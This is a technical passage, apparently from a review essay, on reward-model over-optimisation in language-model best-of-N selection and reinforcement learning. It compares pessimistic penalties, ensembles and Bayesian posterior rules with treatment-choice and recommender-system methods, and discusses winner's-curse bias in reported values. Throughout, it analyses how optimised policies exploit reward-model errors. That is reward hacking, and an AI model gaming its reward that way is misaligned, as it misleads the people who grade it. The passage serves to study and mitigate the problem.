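However, the comparison may overstate the benefit of using the variance. The ordinary objective used a KL coefficient of 1, while the variance-aware objective used the variance as its coefficient, which averaged more than 4 when the team measured it on benchmark responses. The KL penalty was therefore probably much heavier overall for the variance-aware policies, and a policy that moves less is less likely to end up worse than it started. A third set of runs with a constant coefficient of about 4 would show how much of the benefit comes from varying the penalty with each response's uncertainty.

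Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern in six further comparisons, in which a large language model gave a range of plausible scores for each response. They drew the training reward at random from that range and treated the range's midpoint as the true reward. The errors were therefore independent, averaged zero and had exactly the variance the method assumed. Such runs can show that pessimism works when the uncertainty estimates are right, but not whether real estimates are right.

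### What the gold models leave out

The choice of judge affects how much over-optimisation researchers measure. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their reinforcement-learning policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences as the ensemble and a general language model not trained on those preferences. They found more over-optimisation with the language model, probably because it shared fewer of the ensemble's mistakes.

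The experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues avoid that problem, because their proxies learned from the gold model's labels and the gold score is the truth by definition. But like Gao and colleagues' experiments, they leave out mistakes that human annotators share. An ensemble can reveal at least some of the errors that remain there, so its benefits may be smaller in practice than in these experiments.

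The posterior rule has not been fully tested either. The ensembles had no prior to lower the scores of unfamiliar responses, and the Laplace approximation left the plug-in score unchanged. Duan and colleagues' Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model may not select by the posterior mean.

A more direct test could use data like those Coste and colleagues generated, with five proxy scores and a gold score for each of 12,500 responses to a prompt. After putting the scores on a common scale, one could compute each response's error and check how well disagreement among the proxy scores predicts it for the 100 responses with the highest mean proxy score. Gleave and Irving's correlation of 0.36 comes from ordinary pairs of summaries. The correlation could be higher among the top responses, because disagreement grows under optimisation, or lower, because selecting by the mean favours responses that all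 the reward models overrate.

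## Two treatments and an open-ended set of outputs

Logan and colleagues' transplant rule chose between two drugs that doctors had already given to similar patients, and the data included who survived. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning work under different conditions, and each difference could mean that a rule that is safe for treatments is unsafe for a language model. The conditions for recommender systems fall between those for treatments and those for language models.

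| | Two treatments | Recommender system | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 2 | Thousands or more | N drafts | Every possible response |
| Overlap | Usually good | Good for popular items only | Good for ordinary responses only | Gets worse during training |
| Data | Measured outcomes | Measured clicks | Choices between pairs | Choices between pairs |
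| Options adapt to the scores | No | Slowly, if creators respond | No | Yes |

### From two options to 500

Suppose N options are equally good, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation one. The option with the highest estimate is then the one with the largest error, M. For any positive t,

$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tM}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t e_i}\big] = N e^{t^2/2}$$

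The first step holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second because the largest of N positive terms can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (log N)/t + t/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2 log N), where it equals √(2 log N).

| Options | Average largest error | √(2 log N) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 3.53 |
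| 60,000 | 4.27 | 4.69 |

Increasing the number of options from 2 to 500 makes the largest error more than five times as big, but increasing it from 500 to 60,000 adds only another 40%.

This growth doesn't weaken the case for the posterior rule if the prior is right, because selection doesn't bias a posterior mean however many options there are. But it does increase the error that a wrong prior causes. In the earlier example, true values and noise both have variance 1. A chooser who thinks the true values have variance 4 multiplies scores by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and so overstates the winner's value by 0.3 times its score. That averages 0.24 points with two options and 1.29 with 500. A prior that is good enough for choosing between two drugs may therefore be too inaccurate for best-of-500.

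A longer list of options is also more likely to include rare failures. If one response in 1,000 contains something that the reward model badly overrates, the chance of including at least one such response is 0.2% with two responses, 39% with 500, and practically certain with 60,000. A two-drug trial doesn't have this problem, because researchers know both drugs before they start and can study each one.

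The theory of pessimism shows the same dependence on the number of options. As Zhou and colleagues explain, the usual bound on a greedy rule's loss depends on the largest uncertainty among the options, whereas the pessimistic rule's bound depends only on the uncertainty about the best option. The two uncertainties are nearly the same when there are two well-tested treatments, but when there are thousands of options, the largest uncertainty is about one that hardly anyone has tried.

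### Evidence from recommender systems

A recommender system has many more options than a doctor, and it shows some of them far more often than others. Jeunen and Goethals (2022), in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, extend work they published in 2021 on this problem. They predict clicks with ridge regression, which is equivalent to Bayesian linear regression with a normal prior centred on zero. This model has exact formulas for the posterior mean μ and standard deviation s of each item's expected reward. The pessimistic policy recommends the item with the highest lower bound:

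$$\arg\max_a \; \mu(x, a) - \alpha\, s(x, a)$$

Suppose a system has shown item A 10,000 times and got 200 clicks, and has shown item B ten times and got one. If each item has its own parameter, the posterior mean is clicks divided by the sum of views and λ, a constant that is larger when the prior is tighter. With λ = 10, the estimated click rate is 2.0% for A and 5.0% for B, so the posterior rule recommends B. The posterior standard deviations are about 0.14 and 3.2 percentage points. Subtracting α = 2 standard deviations from each mean gives lower bounds of 1.7% for A and −1.3% for B, so the pessimistic rule recommends A. With λ = 100, the posterior mean for B falls to 0.9%, and the posterior rule recommends A too.

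This kind of mistake is common when there are many items. If 1,000 items each have a true click rate of 2% and the system has shown each one ten times, about 180 will have at least one click by luck.

The survey *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) describes how Jeunen and Goethals tested their method. They generated logs under a range of conditions, trained reward models on them, and ran simulated A/B tests of the resulting policies. They compared the click rates of lower-bound policies with those of policies that acted on maximum-likelihood or maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimates. Jeunen and Goethals report that pessimism significantly increased performance across a wide range of environments. It helped most when the logging policy had explored little, when there were few training samples, and when there were many items.

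The MAP policy allows a direct test of the posterior rule, which the language-model experiments lacked. In ridge regression, the most probable parameters are also the posterior mean, and the predicted reward is linear in them, so the MAP policy and the posterior rule recommend the same items. Rather than just beating an ensemble average, pessimism therefore beat a true posterior mean here.

This doesn't contradict the proof by Aouali and colleagues that the posterior rule does best on average over the prior, because neither a simulator's click rates nor a real shop's follow a ridge regression's generic prior. The comparison may also favour pessimism, because the experimenters tuned α. Setting α to zero gives the posterior rule, so a well-tuned lower bound should rarely do worse. The survey lists the need for tuning as a drawback, along with the assumption that the reward estimates are conditionally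 unbiased. That assumption rules out the shared errors that worry the sceptics.

All three conditions in which pessimism helped most are more typical of language models than of two-drug trials. This suggests that the case for an extra penalty gets stronger as the number of options grows and there is less data on each one. The method is harder to transfer, because it relies on a linear model. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) adds that the exact Bayesian formulas require a known prior. That paper extends pessimism from single items to ranked lists, which are closer to text because a system that picks an ordered list of five items from 100 has about nine billion options.

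### How much overlap a language model has

Hospital records often lack overlap too, so the difference between medicine and language models is one of degree.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a measure of overlap that works for both. They ask how well a reference policy π_ref covers some better policy π* that one would like to match. The coverage coefficient is the average factor by which π* raises the probability of its own responses:

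$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

In a trial that assigns two treatments by coin toss, a rule that always gives the better one has C = 2. If the data came instead from doctors who gave that treatment to only 5% of similar patients, C would be 20. For a language model, let π* be the reference policy restricted to good responses. If one response in ten is good, C is 10, and if one in 1,000 is, C is 1,000. A policy that always returned the same long answer would have an extremely large C, because the reference policy almost never produces that exact text. The reference policy can therefore have reasonable overlap with a policy that targets a kind of response, but not with one that targets a single long response.

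Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method and any sufficiently large C, there is a problem on which the method loses at least ¼√C·ε compared with π*. The best methods come within a constant factor of this bound. If a reward model were as accurate on responses from the reference policy as an outcome model is on patients, going from C = 2 to C = 1,000 would make the bound about 22 times as large. A sufficiently accurate reward model could offset this increase.

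The limit applies to the worst case, so a Bayesian with the right prior could do better on average. The limit also requires the reward model to be accurate on ordinary responses. If annotators compared responses from a different model, ε could be large even where C is small.

### Best-of-N and a safer alternative

Best-of-N does not always reach this limit. Let Δ be the size of the reward model's error on a response. Rewriting an average over any policy π as a weighted average over the reference policy, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

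$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\Delta\right] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{2}\right]}\;\varepsilon \;=\; \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\varepsilon$$

Here C^π is the coverage coefficient of π itself. Best-of-N can't make a response more than N times as likely, so C^π is at most N and the average error of the chosen response is at most √N·ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound that Huang and colleagues prove has this form, up to a constant factor:

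$$\text{loss} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

As N grows, the term for the risk of having no good draft to choose from shrinks, and the term for the risk of choosing an overrated one grows. The next table sets C to 10, ε to 0.01 and the unknown constants to one, so only the pattern matters.

| Drafts | Risk of no good draft | Risk of an overrated draft | Total |
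|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 280 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Huang and colleagues also prove that the rise actually occurs on some problems, even ones with good coverage. A developer would have to stop near the best N, which depends on the prompt and on quantities nobody knows in advance. Even at the best N, the guaranteed loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3), slower than the ideal rate of ε.

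Best-of-N does much better if no response in π* is more than C∞ times as likely as under the reference policy. The shortage term then falls as exp(−N/C∞). With C∞ = 10 and ε = 0.01, 46 drafts bring the total to about 0.08. This condition is natural for problems with checkable answers, where π* can be the reference policy restricted to correct responses. Every correct response then becomes more likely by the same factor, so C∞ equals C. For other choices of π*, C∞ can be far larger than C. If π* gives 1% of its probability to responses that it makes 1,000 times as likely and leaves the rest almost unchanged, C is about 11 and C∞ is 1,000.

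Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the policy that maximises the average score minus a penalty on its own coverage coefficient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big] - \frac{\beta}{2}\big(C^{\pi} - 1\big)$$

This penalty is β times the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by (r̂ − λ)/β if its score r̂ is above a threshold λ, and by zero otherwise. The algorithm draws N responses and uses them to estimate λ. It then accepts or rejects responses at random, with acceptance probability proportional to this weight, until it accepts one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and score 1 and 3 points above the threshold, the best policy makes the higher-scoring one 3 times as likely as the other. With a KL penalty, which gives exponential weights, it would be about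 55 times as likely at β = 0.5.

The chi-squared penalty also prevents the catastrophic Goodhart effect in Kwa and colleagues' example, at least for their power law. In that example, a policy could raise the probability of a vastly overrated response from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 with a KL divergence of only 0.002 nats. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor by which probabilities rise, and that logarithm is about 18 for this response. The chi-squared divergence averages the factor itself, which is 100 million, so the same change produces a penalty of about 5,000.

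With β set to ε/√C, the loss is at most a constant times √C·ε, which matches the limit. For any fixed β, the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows, so extra computation is safe. Choosing the best β requires knowing ε and C, but a poor choice weakens the guarantee without removing it.

This kind of pessimism needs no posterior, because it penalises a response for being unlikely under the reference policy, however certain the reward model is about the score. The guarantee also covers mistakes that a whole ensemble shares, because ε measures actual error, not disagreement. Suppose one ordinary response in 10,000 is confident nonsense, and every reward model overrates it by half the scale. If the other scores are exact, ε is 0.005, and with C = 10 the limit is about 0.016, again up to a constant. A shared mistake about a common kind of response would make ε large, and no choice of β would help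 much.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with 20,000 responses per prompt from each language model. The next table shows the percentage change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, compared with the model's ordinary answers. Both methods could use up to 8,192 drafts.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
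| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N gave worse answers than no selection, and pessimism prevented this. With the two strongest, pessimism made almost no difference. Across three sets of problems and four reward models, pessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison used the best β for the pessimistic method but a fixed, very large N for best-of-N. A developer who tuned N as well would probably see a smaller gap.

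Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences were small because the answers were simply right or wrong. Their theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case. They expect larger differences when answers are graded more finely, such as by whether each step of a proof is correct, but they have not tested this.

### Comparisons in place of outcomes

A hospital can estimate survival on melphalan from melphalan patients alone. Preference data, by contrast, determine the scores for a prompt only up to a constant. They never reduce the uncertainty about that constant, so a posterior for the scores will include that uncertainty.

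Suppose responses A and B to the same prompt each have a reward with posterior variance 1, and the two rewards have correlation 0.95. The variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_A - r_B) = 1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.95 = 0.1$$

Nearly all of the uncertainty is about the level that A and B share. If the posterior is normal and B leads by 0.3 on average, B is better with probability 83%. Someone who treated the uncertainties about A and B as independent would calculate a variance of 2 for the difference and a probability of only 58%.

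The posterior rule handles this without any adjustment, because the unknown constant raises or lowers every response's posterior mean equally. Penalising each response for its own variance changes nothing in this example, where the variances are equal, but it can select the worse response when they differ. Suppose one plausible reward function scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.6, and another, equally probable, scores A at 1.7 and B at 3.4. The posterior means are 1 and 2, and the variances are 0.49 and 1.96. Subtracting the variance leaves 0.51 for A and 0.04 for B, so the penalty selects A, even though B is better under both reward functions.

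As with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' worst-case rule, the remedy is to measure every score relative to a fixed reference response. If A is the reference, B's score relative to A has mean 1 and variance 0.49. B's penalised score is then 0.51 and A's is zero, so the rule picks B.

A related problem is that small ensembles give noisy variance estimates. Suppose each of five reward models adds its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. The constant has variance 0.95 across models, and the part of the score that differs between responses has variance 0.05. The sample variance of each response's scores then includes twice the chance covariance between the two parts. This term has a standard deviation of about 0.22, roughly four times the 0.05 that the penalty is meant to measure. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt before computing the variance removes most of this noise.

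Comparisons also provide much less information about each option. A medical study has hundreds or thousands of patients for two treatments, whereas annotators usually compare a given pair of responses once or a few times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even 100 comparisons of the same two responses would estimate the difference between their scores with a standard error of at least 0.2. A reward model's predictions about a new response therefore depend almost entirely on that response's similarity to others. Preferences are also a less direct measure of the goal than medical outcomes are. The transplant rule is meant to increase survival at one year, which is the outcome measured, but an annotator can prefer a wrong answer.

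### A policy that changes with its scores

A statistician's model can overestimate a drug's effect without changing it. Likewise, in best-of-N, the language model writes the drafts without any influence from the reward model. Best-of-N is therefore like a treatment problem with many options that have each had little testing.

Reinforcement learning changes how likely the model is to give each response. Suppose one response in a million is of a kind that the reward model scores 10 points higher than all the others, entirely by mistake. With 500 drafts, best-of-N has a 0.05% chance of finding one. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of such a response by exp(20), or about 485 million, and so gives one more than 99% of the time.

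Training may never find such a response, because the policy learns only from responses it samples. But the policy can reach one gradually if slightly similar responses also score slightly higher. Each update makes those responses more common, and the next samples include more extreme ones. Overlap therefore gets worse during training, while the posterior still reflects comparisons from before training began. The analogy is weakest here, because evidence that a posterior was accurate for the initial policy's responses is only weak evidence that it is accurate for the final policy's.

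Building pessimism into the training is a partial answer. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several policies on separate parts of the preference data and combine them to favour responses on which the policies agree. Their guarantee requires the data to cover only one good policy, rather than every policy that training might reach. However, the guarantee applies to a simplified setting in which the method learns about each prompt and response separately, without generalising from similar text. Splitting the data also doesn't remove mistakes that annotators make throughout the data.

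Starting from a more cautious policy may not help either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes later exploitation worse, although their evidence is weak. A more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and refit the reward model, much as doctors would run a new trial for a new drug. This restores overlap for a while, but the developer has to repeat it as the policy changes.

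## Whether the reported value of the chosen policy can be trusted

A Bayesian treatment rule comes with an estimate of its own value and a credible interval, both computed from the posterior draws that chose the rule. The model that selects the policy therefore also grades it. If f̂ is the model's prediction, f the truth and g the chosen rule, the reported value exceeds the true value by

$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\hat f(X, g(X)) - f(X, g(X))\big]$$

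The reported value of the chosen policy exceeds its true value by the model's average error on the options it chose, and options with positive errors are more likely to be chosen. This excess averages zero if the prior is correct, but it can be large if the prior is wrong, and the usual checks on a model may not reveal it.

### Promised gains where the true gain is zero

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that fit a model to data, optimise a decision with it and report the improvement. They found 55. Of these, 53 used a model to estimate the outcomes nobody had observed, and 35 of those used the same model they had used to choose the policy. Nine papers gave a confidence interval for the improvement, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimisation.

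Four defences of this practice are common: the model is accurate on held-out data, the historical treatments were random, the model is flexible enough to contain the truth, and the policy is graded with a second model fitted to separate data. Bastani and colleagues construct cases where these defences fail.

In one case, the benefit of a dose rises in a straight line up to 99% of the maximum dose and then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited randomised data, has a typical error of only about 6% of the peak benefit. Choosing the dose with the highest predicted benefit means choosing the maximum, where the line predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit but the true benefit is zero. Checking that prediction with a second model fitted to fresh data doesn't help, because the second model would be the same line.

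The other case satisfies all four defences and is closer to a Bayesian rule, because it uses ridge regression, whose estimate is a posterior mean. An agency sends refugees to town A or town B. Each refugee has a trait x, which averages zero, and an expected outcome of bx in either town, so no assignment rule can raise the average outcome above zero. Nearly everyone in the data went to B, so the data show how much x matters there but hardly anything about A. Ridge regression splits the effect evenly between a general effect of x and an extra effect in B. The resulting rule sends people with positive x to B and everyone else to A, and the model predicts an average outcome of about 0.2b.

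Bastani and colleagues do not examine credible intervals, but they are easy to work out in this example. Let b be 1, and suppose all 10,000 refugees in the data went to B.

| Prior standard deviation of each effect | Reported value | 95% credible interval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.35 to 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0 |

The wide prior gives the same overestimate of the gain, but its interval includes zero, whereas the tight prior's interval excludes the true gain. A Bayesian posterior therefore avoids the problem only if the prior is wide enough to allow for the true gain, and the point estimate alone doesn't show whether it is.

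Bastani and colleagues also simulated a realistic version, with 43 locations, 33,000 refugees for training and 1,000 for testing. Each person's chance of a job was the average of a personal term and a location term. Every location was filled to capacity, so rearranging people could not change the overall employment rate. Yet when the same boosted trees were used to choose the policy and evaluate it, the estimated gain was around 60%. Two other kinds of model also produced false gains, though smaller ones. Evaluating the boosted trees' policy with models fitted to resampled data reduced the false gain, but it was still large. None of the models tested was Bayesian.

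### A check on real refugees

Inverse probability weighting avoids the model's predictions altogether. It uses only people whom the agency happened to send where the new policy would have sent them, and weights each one by the inverse of the chance of that assignment. The estimate is unbiased if those chances are known, but very noisy. With 43 equally large locations, only about 23 of 1,000 people would match. A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's predictions and uses the matched people to correct them:

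$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat f(x_i, g_i) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_i = g_i\}}{\pi(a_i)}\big(y_i - \hat f(x_i, a_i)\big)\right]$$

Here a_i is the location person i went to, g_i is the location the policy recommends, and π(a_i) is the probability of being assigned to a_i. If these probabilities are correct, errors in the model only add noise.

The team whose 2018 proposal inspired the simulation replied with such estimates in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), using records from a large American resettlement agency. One of their models was BART, the tree model used in Logan and colleagues' rule. The table gives gains in percentage points over an employment rate of about 34%, with 95% intervals.

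| Model that chose the assignment | Model's own estimate | Doubly robust | Matched people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
| BART | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |

In five of six variants of the BART analysis, the model's own estimate of the policy's value was lower than the doubly robust estimate. Bansak and colleagues find no sign of the optimiser's curse and suggest that shrinkage protected against it, provided the prior is reasonable. The result is encouraging for Bayesian rules, but the intervals are too wide for it to be conclusive. For boosted trees, the doubly robust interval is compatible with no gain. The six variants also share much of their data, so they aren't independent confirmations.

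### Shrinkage against other corrections

Someone who wants to correct a winner's estimate first has to decide what it should estimate. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the true value of the option chosen from the true value of the best option. The gap between the two is the regret, so

$$\underbrace{(\hat\mu_{k} - \mu_{k})}_{\text{error about the chosen option}} - \underbrace{(\hat\mu_{k} - \mu_{*})}_{\text{error about the best option}} = \underbrace{\mu_{*} - \mu_{k}}_{\text{regret}}$$

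where k is the chosen option and a star marks the best one. A method can do well on one of these errors and badly on the other.

The simplest correction is to choose the policy with half the data and estimate its value with the other half. This removes the bias but leads to worse choices. For example, if two treatments differ by a fifth of a standard deviation and 50 people receive each, Berman and colleagues' formula gives a 16% chance of picking the worse treatment with all the data and a 24% chance with half.

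Empirical Bayes, which Moon applied to government spending, uses all the data. But with only two options, the amount of shrinkage is a rough guess. Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 1. If the estimates are 1 apart, the method treats the whole difference as noise and reports their average for both. If they are 2 apart, it halves the difference. When one option really is much better, the method understates its value.

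Berman and colleagues compared these and other corrections in simulations. One was based on the A/B testing platform Optimizely, with 5,700 visitors and 2 to 10 options, 82% of which had no real effect. Empirical Bayes had the smallest mean squared error when there were few options, but correction by resampling overtook it as the number grew. Cross-fitting, which swaps the two halves of the data and averages the results, had the least bias with few options. They recommend their own method for confidence intervals. The uncorrected estimates led to the lowest regret throughout, which fits the earlier finding that equal shrinkage changes the reported value but not the choice.

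### When the prior is wrong

Mudd and colleagues at Meta tested how sensitive shrinkage is to the prior. They simulated experiments, kept the statistically significant ones and compared the estimated effects with the true ones. A normal prior with the right mean and variance removed the selection bias. When the true effects had much heavier tails than the prior, shrinkage did worse than no correction, because it pulled real successes too far towards zero.

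Their hybrid method therefore gives each experiment its own prior variance, which grows with the estimate. If θ̂ is the estimated effect, σ² its sampling variance and τ the usual prior variance, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta_{\text{hybrid}} = \frac{v}{v + \sigma^2}\,\hat\theta, \qquad v = \frac{\hat\theta^2 + \tau}{4}$$

| Raw estimate (σ² = τ = 1) | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
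| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.6 |

Meta had repeated 167 experiments on new samples. Compared with no correction, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average gap between the first estimate and the repeat by 12%, and the hybrid reduced it by 21%. In a shorter version of the paper from 2025, Mudd and colleagues report that the 90% intervals contained the target 92% of the time without correction and 91% of the time with either kind of shrinkage. Selection had apparently done little harm to the uncorrected intervals, so this was not a hard test of coverage.

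The hybrid method would be dangerous for reward models. It shrinks extreme estimates less because the noise in a large A/B test is close to normal with a known variance, so an enormous estimate is probably a real effect. With a reward model, an enormous score may well be a mistake, and heavy-tailed errors call for shrinking extreme scores more.

Mudd and colleagues also show when conditioning on the data is not enough. If a company tests many different features and estimates the effects of those it launches, a correct posterior needs no adjustment for selection. But if it tests one feature repeatedly and analyses only the tests that passed, it must adjust for selection. A developer who evaluates one policy on several sets of prompts and reports only the favourable results is in the second situation.

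### When several rules tie for best

Reporting a single rule can also hide how many others would have done as well. If no patient in the data is between 60 and 61, "treat everyone over 60.2" and "treat everyone over 60.7" have the same estimated value. Ye (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning*, computes a posterior for the set of optimal rules. For each draw, the analyst gives every person in the data a random weight and finds all the rules that are best under those weights.

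The draws give the probability that a proposed rule is among the best, or that every best rule stays within a budget. They can also be used to compare types of rule. In data on 9,223 applicants to an American job-training programme, the best small decision tree had a 94.8% probability of having higher value than the best linear rule. This probability may be too high, because a more flexible type of rule can fit more of the noise in each draw. If two types are really equally good, Ye's theorem guarantees that the estimated difference shrinks to zero, but not that the probability settles near one half.

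The reported value of the best rule has a similar problem. In the same data, the plug-in estimate for linear rules was at the 31st percentile of the posterior for the optimal value, and the estimate for trees was at the 23rd. The maximum of noisy estimates is already too high on average, taking a new maximum in every draw adds to the excess, and Ye's default prior adds no shrinkage that could offset it. The low percentiles are therefore weak support for Ye's suggestion that plug-in estimates may understate the optimal value. Berman and colleagues use the same kind of gap between the plug-in estimate and the redrawn values as an estimate of the bias, which their bootstrap correction subtracts.

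### Grading an optimised language model

A developer can compute the same kind of interval for a reward model by averaging each posterior draw's scores over the optimised policy's answers. Suppose the average reward is 2.0, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 2.1. If every draw overrates a quarter of the answers by two points, the true average is 1.5. More prompts and more draws would only narrow the interval around the wrong number, because the interval covers uncertainty within the reward model but not bias that all the draws share.

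Human labels can correct an automatic judge's average score, but the labelled answers have to resemble the ones being evaluated. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) considers a developer with many unlabelled answers from a new model and a few labelled ones from an older model. A common correction, prediction-powered inference, adjusts the judge's average score on the new answers by its average error on the labelled ones. If the judge is accurate on the old model's short answers but overrates the new model's long ones by half a point, the correction is zero and the estimate stays half a point too high.

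Reweighting the old answers by how likely the new model is to give them, as in the refugee estimates, usually fails for text. If the new model makes each token of a 300-token answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes more than two million times as likely. In a simulation by Xiang and colleagues with little overlap, nearly all the weights were close to zero and the correction almost vanished. Their alternative gives more weight to labelled answers that are similar in meaning to the new ones, and it had the smallest error in that simulation. But it can't supply labels for a kind of answer that the old model never gave, and answers with similar meanings may still differ in the feature that the reward model overrates.

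The direct solution is to label a random sample of the optimised policy's own answers. Developers have a large advantage over doctors here, because they can run two policies on the same prompt and generate new answers at any time, whereas a doctor can't give one patient both treatments. This removes the overlap problem for evaluation. If 60% of the answers are correct, checking 400 of them estimates the accuracy to within about 5 percentage points.

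A trial of the transplant rule would take far longer. It would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the rule's one-percentage-point gain in survival over giving everyone melphalan. The two policies differ only in how they treat lymphoma patients, so a trial restricted to those patients would need about 1,400 per group, each followed for a year.

The trial would measure survival itself, but new human labels may repeat the earlier annotators' mistakes. Where possible, the grade should therefore come from a correctness check or from experts who didn't supply the training preferences.

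Any of these checks is no longer independent once it influences the choice. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model on separate samples of 400 answers and releases the one with the highest measured accuracy. That measurement will be about 4.6 points too high on average, so the developer needs a fresh sample to estimate the released version's accuracy.
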